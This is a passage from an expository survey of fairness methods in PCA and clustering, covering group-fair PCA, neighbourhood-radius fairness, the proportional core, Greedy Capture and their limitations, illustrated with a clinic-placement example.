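In other cases a small penalty has no effect. In the earlier example, where one group varied only horizontally and the other only vertically, ordinary PCA remains the best choice until $\lambda$ reaches 1.5, when the solution jumps to equal losses. More generally, a small penalty has no effect if the worst-off group's variation along the kept directions is uncorrelated with its variation along the dropped ones. If several groups tie for worst off, it is enough that this holds for some weighted mixture of them.

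Xu and colleagues tested the method on wrist-worn motion sensors from a US health survey. They described the average day of 6,055 people in 288 five-minute intervals and compressed it to two numbers. They fitted the method to 80% of the people, tested it on the rest, and repeated this for 30 random splits. With a penalty of 0.1, the largest excess loss among four age groups typically fell by 18.5% on the test data, and the total error rose by only 0.053%. The table gives the median excess loss of each group:

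| Age | Ordinary PCA | Penalty of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6–17 | 291 | 237 |
| 18–39 | 151 | 179 |
| 40–64 | 85 | 108 |
| 65 and over | 132 | 150 |

The improvement is almost entirely a transfer of accuracy between groups. Three of the four groups lost accuracy, and their losses nearly cancelled the children's gain, so the total error hardly changed. That is still an improvement for anyone who gives priority to the worst-off group, but the figure of 0.053% understates how much accuracy the adults lost. Children's activity also varies more from person to person than adults', so their error would tend to be larger in absolute terms even if every group lost the same share of its variance. Xu and colleagues measured only how well the two numbers reproduce people's days, so the experiment doesn't show whether any later decision about the children would be better.

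### More than two groups

Equal loss is not always possible with three groups. Tantipongpipat and colleagues give an example with two features and these covariance matrices:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

No single direction gives all three groups the same excess loss. The best one gives them losses of about 0.34, 1.30 and 1.30. Minimising the largest loss also barely constrains the losses of the better-off groups, so a program could make the first group's loss much larger without affecting the objective.

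In the same example, the relaxed program reports a largest loss of 1.06, which no single direction can achieve. For $k$ groups, Tantipongpipat and colleagues prove that

$$\left\lfloor \sqrt{2k + \tfrac14} - \tfrac32 \right\rfloor$$

extra dimensions are enough to match the best fair solution. Dividing people by two sexes, five races and four age bands gives 40 groups, which need at most 7 extra dimensions under this bound, compared with 39 under the 2018 one. In their experiments with four and six groups, nearly every solution needed no extra dimension, and none needed more than one.

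If the limit on the number of dimensions is strict, an exact algorithm runs in polynomial time for any fixed number of groups and dimensions. But the exponent grows with the number of groups and the square of the number of dimensions, so the algorithm is unlikely to be practical for 40 groups.

With no limit on the number of groups, the problem is NP-hard even for a single direction. Tantipongpipat and colleagues proved this for a closely related goal, maximising the least variance that any group keeps. They start from the problem of dividing a network's points into two sets with as many links between them as possible. They design groups that force every coordinate of the chosen direction to have the same size, so only the signs can vary, and each sign assigns one point to one of the two sets.

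The faster methods don't fill this gap. Shen and colleagues leave the case of four or more groups open, because the region of possible losses may not be convex. Matakos and colleagues' method runs with more than two groups and came close to the optimum in their tests, but its guarantees hold only for two. In clustering, Fair-Lloyd's search for a single number also works only for two groups. With more, it has to solve a larger convex problem at each step.

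Small groups also make the losses harder to estimate. In one of Xu and colleagues' simulations, with three groups of 100 to 300 people and 200 features, a penalty of 0.5 lowered the largest true excess loss by 25.5%, compared with 39.3% when there were three times as many people. In the smaller samples, raising the penalty further slightly increased the largest loss. If an organisation divides its data into 40 groups, some may contain only a few dozen people, and the group with the largest measured loss may be the one with the noisiest data.

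## A nearby cluster centre for each person and each large coalition

The clustering rules so far compare predefined groups, so they need a group label for each person. Two other notions work without labels. The neighbourhood-radius guarantee gives each person a centre about as near as one would expect from the local population density. The core, an idea from game theory, lets any large enough set of people object to the chosen centres.

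One example illustrates both criteria. Twelve people need three clinics. Five live in each of two hamlets, which are 1 km apart and small enough to treat as single points. The other two people live alone, each 100 km from everyone else. K-median gives each lone person a clinic and makes the hamlets share the third, so five people travel 1 km each, for a total of 5 km. Putting a clinic in each hamlet would make one lone person travel 100 km. The k-median plan therefore has a much lower total distance, but it gives two people two clinics and leaves the other ten to share one.

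### The neighbourhood radius

If $k$ centres serve $n$ people, each centre serves $n/k$ people on average. Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2019), in *A Center in Your Neighborhood*, argue that a person can therefore reasonably hope for a centre no farther away than their $n/k$-th closest neighbour, counting themselves as the first. They call this distance the neighbourhood radius:

$$NR(i) = \min\{r : \text{at least } n/k \text{ people live within distance } r \text{ of } i\}$$

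A set of centres $S$ is $\alpha$-fair if $d(i,S) \le \alpha \cdot NR(i)$ for every person $i$. Later papers often call this individual fairness, but it differs from individual fairness in classification, which requires that similar people receive similar treatment.

In the example, $n/k$ is 4. People in the hamlets have a radius of 0, because each hamlet has at least four people living at the same point, and the lone people have a radius of 100 km. Under the k-median plan, five people with a radius of 0 travel 1 km, so the plan isn't $\alpha$-fair for any $\alpha$. A plan with a clinic in each hamlet is 1-fair, wherever the third clinic goes.

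It isn't always possible to give everyone a centre within their radius. Suppose 12 people live at the corners of three squares that are far apart, each with 1 km sides, and the only roads run along the sides. With four centres, $n/k$ is 3 and everyone's radius is 1 km. At least one square gets at most one centre, so someone there has to travel at least 2 km. No algorithm can therefore guarantee a factor below 2 for every kind of distance. If people can walk straight across the squares, the same example only rules out factors below $\sqrt2$, and Jung and colleagues left open what the best factor is in the plane. They also proved that deciding whether a 1-fair solution exists is NP-complete.

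A simple algorithm achieves the factor of 2:

1. Find the remaining person with the smallest radius and put a centre at their home.
2. Remove everyone whose distance from this centre is at most their own radius plus the radius of the person who lives there.
3. Repeat until nobody remains.

Each person removed has a radius at least as large as that of the person at the centre, so they are at most twice their own radius away from the centre. Step 2 also ensures that the circles around the centres, each with the radius of the person who lives there, do not overlap. Each circle contains at least $n/k$ people, so the algorithm never needs more than $k$ centres.

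In the example, the algorithm puts a clinic in one hamlet, which also removes both lone people, because 100 is at most 100 plus 0. It then puts a clinic in the other hamlet and stops with one clinic unused. The town can give that clinic to a lone person, since an extra clinic never makes anyone's journey longer.

### A test on addresses in two counties

Jung and colleagues placed 100 centres among 537,514 addresses in Fairfax County, Virginia, and 370,776 in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. They used a refined version of the algorithm that searches for the smallest factor between 1 and 2 it can achieve with 100 centres. The results for Fairfax were:

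| Algorithm | Worst ratio of distance to radius | Average distance | Longest distance | Standard deviation of addresses per centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood radius | 1.34 | 1.37 km | 10.0 km | 1,032 |
| k-means | 1.46 | 1.22 km | 5.7 km | 1,344 |
| k-median | 1.80 | 1.39 km | 6.4 km | 1,630 |
| k-center | 2.58 | 1.68 km | 2.9 km | 2,758 |

The fair algorithm put more centres in dense areas, which spread the addresses more evenly across centres. Its average distance was slightly lower than the k-median algorithm's, probably because the k-median algorithm found a poor solution. The k-means algorithm had the lowest average distance of the three, and the fair algorithm's was 13% higher.

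The worst ratio fell only modestly, from 1.46 with k-means to 1.34, while the longest journey nearly doubled. Jung and colleagues say that only a few residents of very sparse areas travel that far. In Allegheny the worst ratio fell from 1.57 to 1.34, and the average distance was 17% higher than with k-means.

### Keeping total distance low as well

The factor-2 algorithm ignores total distance. *Individual Fairness for k-Clustering* (Mahabadi and Vakilian, 2020) gave the first algorithm with guarantees on both total distance and each person's distance to a centre relative to their radius. The algorithm picks separate circles that must each contain a centre, then keeps swapping up to four centres at a time as long as this lowers the total distance by enough. On three standard datasets, its total distance (the k-median objective) was on average 1.86 times lower than that of Jung and colleagues'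 algorithm, and its worst ratio of distance to radius was 1.26 times higher.

Chakrabarty and Negahbani (2021), in *Better Algorithms for Individually Fair k-Clustering*, used a linear program in which centres can be partly open and nobody may use a centre outside their radius. The algorithm then rounds the solution to whole centres. The proven factors for k-median are:

| Method | Total distance | Individual radius |
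|---|---|---|
| Mahabadi and Vakilian | 84 | 7 |
| Chakrabarty and Negahbani | 8 | 8 |
| Vakilian and Yalçıner | just over 7.08 | 3 |

Results on ordinary data are much better than these worst-case factors. In Chakrabarty and Negahbani's experiments, the clustering objective was almost always within 1% of the optimum and never more than 15% above it, and nobody was more than 1.27 times their radius from the nearest centre.

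The factors for total distance are relative to the smallest total achievable when every radius is respected exactly, and that total can itself be large. In the clinic example it is 100 km instead of 5 km, so the price of fairness is 20. Allowing everyone to travel three times their radius wouldn't help, because a radius of zero stays zero when tripled.

Facility location is a related problem in which the number of centres isn't fixed, but each one costs money to open. In *Individually Fair Facility Location* (November 2026), Dabas, Khuller and Maiti give an efficient algorithm that keeps the total cost within 1.725 times that of the cheapest strictly fair plan, with nobody travelling more than three times their radius. They also prove that, unless P = NP, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can reduce that multiple below three and still keep the cost within a constant factor of the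 optimum. This rules out a claim published earlier in 2026 that an algorithm could respect every radius exactly at no more than twice the optimal cost.

The proof starts from set cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets that together contain every element. Each set becomes a possible site and each element becomes two people. They live 1 km from the sites whose sets contain their element and 3 km from all the others, and everyone's radius is 1 km. If everyone travels less than 3 km, the open sites must cover every element. An algorithm that kept travel distances short would therefore find small covers, and finding small covers is known to be hard.

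In the experiments, the algorithm placed a centre within the required radius of over 99.8% of people, with an objective value 1.8% above a lower bound on the optimum. A simple greedy method did so for everyone, with an objective value only 1.4% above the bound. The greedy method looks like the better choice on data like these, but the new algorithm has the advantage of a guarantee for harder cases.

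### Coalitions that can name a better centre

The neighbourhood radius protects people individually. *Proportionally Fair Clustering* (Chen, Fain and colleagues, 2019) instead protects coalitions. Any $n/k$ people are numerous enough to deserve their own centre, so they have a justified complaint if some possible centre is closer to each of them than their current one.

Since it may be impossible to avoid every complaint, the approximate version counts only large improvements. A set of centres $X$ is in the $\alpha$-core if there is no coalition $S$ of at least $n/k$ people and no possible centre $y$ such that

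$$\alpha \cdot d(i,y) < d(i,X) \quad \text{for every } i \in S$$

With $\alpha = 2$, for example, a coalition can object only if every member's distance would fall by more than half.

Under the k-median plan, the hamlet without a clinic has five residents, and a coalition needs only four people to object. A clinic in their hamlet would cut their distance from 1 km to 0, so they can object whatever the value of $\alpha$. Once each hamlet has a clinic, no coalition can object, because any four people include at least one hamlet resident, who already travels 0 km.

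| Clinics | Total distance | Worst ratio of distance to radius | Can a coalition object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hamlet, both lone people | 5 km | Infinite | Yes |
| Both hamlets, one lone person | 100 km | 1 | No |
| Both hamlets, third clinic unused | 200 km | 1 | No |

Sometimes every choice of centres leaves a coalition with a complaint. Chen and colleagues give an example with two distant towns, each with three people and three possible sites. The distances in each town are:

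| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Person B | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Person C | 1 | 2 | 4 |

With three centres for six people, any two people can object, and one town gets at most one centre. If that centre is at site 1, A and B would both halve their distance with a centre at site 3. If it is at site 3, A and C would both halve theirs with a centre at site 2. If it is at site 2, B and C would both halve theirs with a centre at site 1. The preferences form a cycle, as in Condorcet's voting paradox, so no clustering is in the $\alpha$-core for any $\alpha$ below 2.

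### Greedy Capture

Chen and colleagues' algorithm, Greedy Capture, draws a circle around every possible centre and expands all the circles at the same speed. When a circle contains $n/k$ uncaptured people, the algorithm opens its centre and captures them. Open circles keep growing and capture anyone they reach. Each opening captures at least $n/k$ new people, so at most $k$ centres open. Everyone then uses the nearest open centre.

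In the clinic example, a clinic opens in each hamlet when the circles have radius 0. The two lone people are too few to open another, so they wait until the hamlets' circles reach them at 100 km. The third clinic is again left over.

The algorithm always finds a clustering in the $(1+\sqrt2)$-core, or about 2.41. To see why, suppose a coalition wants a centre $y$, and its farthest member lives at distance $r$ from $y$. Some member $i$ must live within $r$ of an open centre $x$, or the circle around $y$ would have captured the whole coalition. Let $z$ be $r$ divided by $i$'s distance to $y$. Moving to $y$ then shortens $i$'s journey by a factor of at most $z$. The farthest member can already reach $x$ by going to $y$, then to $i$, then to $x$, which is at most $r + r/z + r$. That member therefore gains a factor of at most $2 + 1/z$. The coalition objects only if both gain enough, and

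$$\min\left(z,\; 2+\frac1z\right) \le 1+\sqrt2$$

for every $z$, with equality when $z = 1+\sqrt2$.

Greedy Capture can still miss an obviously better clustering. If 40% of people live in one town, 60% live in another and there are two centres, it may put both centres in the larger town. The smaller town's residents make up less than half the population, so they can't object. Chen and colleagues also give a linear-programming method that keeps total distance within eight times that of the best core clustering, if one exists. But this method guarantees only the 55-core, which is too weak to be much use on its own.

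Checking an existing clustering is easier. For each possible centre, an auditor divides each person's distance to their current centre by their distance to the possible one, then takes the $n/k$-th largest ratio. The largest of these values across all possible centres is the smallest $\alpha$ for which the clustering passes. A random sample is enough if the auditor ignores coalitions only slightly larger than $n/k$.

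In experiments, ordinary k-means satisfied the core on measurements of 150 iris flowers, but not always on the records of 768 diabetes patients. The two aims conflicted most on 100,000 records of network traffic, where a local search for core clusterings and k-means differed by three to four orders of magnitude on both measures, probably because of extreme outliers. Adding at most three centres to a budget of up to ten nearly reconciled them. None of these datasets involves people who want a nearby facility, so the experiments don't test whether the core makes anyone better off.

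### How close to the core a clustering can get

For seven years, nobody narrowed the gap between 2 and $1+\sqrt2$ for general distances, but Micha and Shah found better results for special cases. Their paper, *Proportionally Fair Clustering Revisited*, showed that Greedy Capture reaches a factor of 2 for straight-line distances, and that an exact core clustering always exists when distances are measured along roads that form a tree.

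Cookson, Deltl and Oh (June 2026) raised the general lower bound to 2.1508 in *Improved Lower Bounds for Proportionally Fair Clustering*. They used a link to majority voting described in *Proportional Clustering, the β-Plurality Problem, and Metric Distortion* (2025), and looked for single-centre cases in which any majority can object. Placing copies of such a case far apart gives an example for the ordinary core, because at least one copy gets too few centres. They then searched by computer for cycles in which a majority always prefers the next centre by as large a factor as possible. The three sites above form such a cycle with a factor of 2, and six sites can reach 2.1019.

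These harder examples don't allow a centre at every person's home. *Optimally Selecting Representative Agents from a Metric Space* (Cookson, Deltl and Oh, August 2026) proves that when every home is a possible site, a clustering in the 2-core always exists. The factor of 2 is the best possible, and the result holds even if any coalition larger than $n/(k+1)$ can object. ChatGPT found the proof after the researchers had it solve the case of a single centre.

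The proof lets centres be partly open and uses a theorem from game theory to show that some fractional solution leaves no coalition with a complaint. Each person then gets a circle just large enough to contain a coalition's share of the centres. The method goes through the circles from smallest to largest and puts a centre at a person's home if their circle doesn't overlap any already chosen. Jung and colleagues' algorithm is almost the same, but its circles are sized to contain neighbours instead of centres. It isn't known whether the fractional solution can be found in polynomial time, so Greedy Capture remains the practical method. When some homes aren't possible sites, the best factor is between 2.1508 and 2.414.

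Kellerhals and Peters (2023) showed in *Proportional Fairness in Clustering* that the core and the neighbourhood radius are closely related. If every home is a possible site, a clustering in the $\alpha$-core gives everyone a centre within $1+\alpha$ times their radius. This is because the $n/k$ people nearest to someone could ask for a centre at that person's home, so at least one of them must already have a centre fairly close by. Conversely, a clustering that gives everyone a centre within $\beta$ times their radius is in the $2\beta$-core, or in the $(1+\beta)$-core if homes are the only possible sites. Kellerhals and Peters also show that a single efficiently computable clustering can achieve both the factor of 2 for the radius and $1+\sqrt2$ for the core.

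### Clusters without centres

Some clusters have no centre. When a teacher divides a class into project teams, for instance, pupils care about who else is in their team. *Proportional Fairness in Non-Centroid Clustering* (Caragiannis, Micha and Shah, 2024) extends the core to such cases. A coalition of at least $n/k$ people can object if all its members would be better off in a cluster of their own. One way to measure a person's loss is the distance to the farthest member of their cluster.

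Suppose the twelve people are split into three clusters. If both hamlets share one cluster and each lone person has their own, the ten people in the hamlets have a loss of 1 km. Either hamlet can then object, because its members would have a loss of 0 in a cluster by themselves. Giving each hamlet its own cluster removes the objection, but the lone people then have to share a cluster with someone 100 km away.

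Greedy Capture needs two changes here. A circle stops growing once it has captured a cluster, and nobody switches clusters at the end, because a distant newcomer would increase the losses of those already there. This version guarantees the 2-core when a person's loss is the distance to the farthest member of their cluster. When the algorithm first captures a member of a coalition, the capturing circle's radius is at most that person's distance to the farthest member of the coalition. Otherwise, a circle around that person would have captured the coalition earlier. Two people in the same circle are at most twice its radius apart, so leaving with the coalition can at best halve this person's loss.

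Bredereck, Deltl and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Core in Max-Loss Non-Centroid Clustering Can Be Empty* that an exact core clustering may not exist, even for nine people and three clusters. No algorithm can guarantee a factor below about 1.149. The best possible factor lies between that and 2, but its exact value is unknown.

A weaker rule, fully justified representation, allows a coalition to object only if each member's new loss would be lower than the lowest present loss of anyone in the coalition. *Unifying Proportional Fairness in Centroid and Non-Centroid Clustering* (Cookson, Shah and Yu, 2025) proves that some clustering always satisfies this rule exactly, even when people care about both their centre and the other members of their cluster, as pupils might care about both their project's topic and their teammates. In that setting, the paper also proves that the 3-core always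 contains a clustering, and it gives a polynomial-time algorithm that approximates the core within a factor of about 6.5.

### Distance, isolation and protected groups

The value of all these guarantees depends on how well the distance is chosen. Two people who live 3 km from a hospital are not equally well served if one has a car and the other needs two buses. Jung and colleagues suggest using travel times and the available transport to define neighbourhoods.

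Comparing distances by their ratio also ignores their absolute size. If the two hamlets were 1 metre apart instead of 1 km, the hamlet without a clinic could still object, and its ratio of distance to radius would still be infinite. Both notions would still require a clinic in each hamlet, so a lone person would have to travel 100 km to save five people from walking 1 metre, which few people would call fair. Ignoring improvements below some minimum distance would avoid this, but someone would have to choose the minimum.

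Isolated people get little protection from either notion. The two lone people can never form a coalition of four, and their neighbourhood radius is so large that a clinic 100 km away satisfies it. The town could build all three clinics in the hamlets without breaking either rule. Chen and colleagues count this resistance to outliers as an advantage, which makes sense if an outlier is a faulty measurement but much less if it is a person who needs a doctor. Jung and colleagues argue more convincingly that people in rural areas expect to travel farther, though this may justify only a longer journey and hardly one of any length.

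*Proportionally Representative Clustering* (2023) points out that the core also allows a large group at a single point to get too few centres for its size. Suppose 1,000 people live in one town, 100 live in another, and there are 11 centres. Placing one centre in the large town and ten in the small one satisfies the core, because everyone has a centre at distance 0. This is harmless if one centre can serve any number of people, but not if the centres are clinics with limited capacity or representatives with votes.

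Chen and colleagues argue that the core can protect a disadvantaged group even when nobody knows who belongs to it. This works if the group has at least $n/k$ members who live close together. A minority spread evenly across a city may have no site that all its members prefer, and a minority with fewer than $n/k$ members is too small to object.

Suppose the two lone people are green and everyone in the hamlets is blue. With a clinic in each hamlet and one for a lone person, blue people travel 0 km and green people travel 50 km on average, yet this plan satisfies both the core and the neighbourhood radius criteria. The k-median plan reduces the green average to 0 km and raises the blue average to only 0.5 km. Minimising the larger of the two group averages would therefore select the k-median plan, which violates both criteria.
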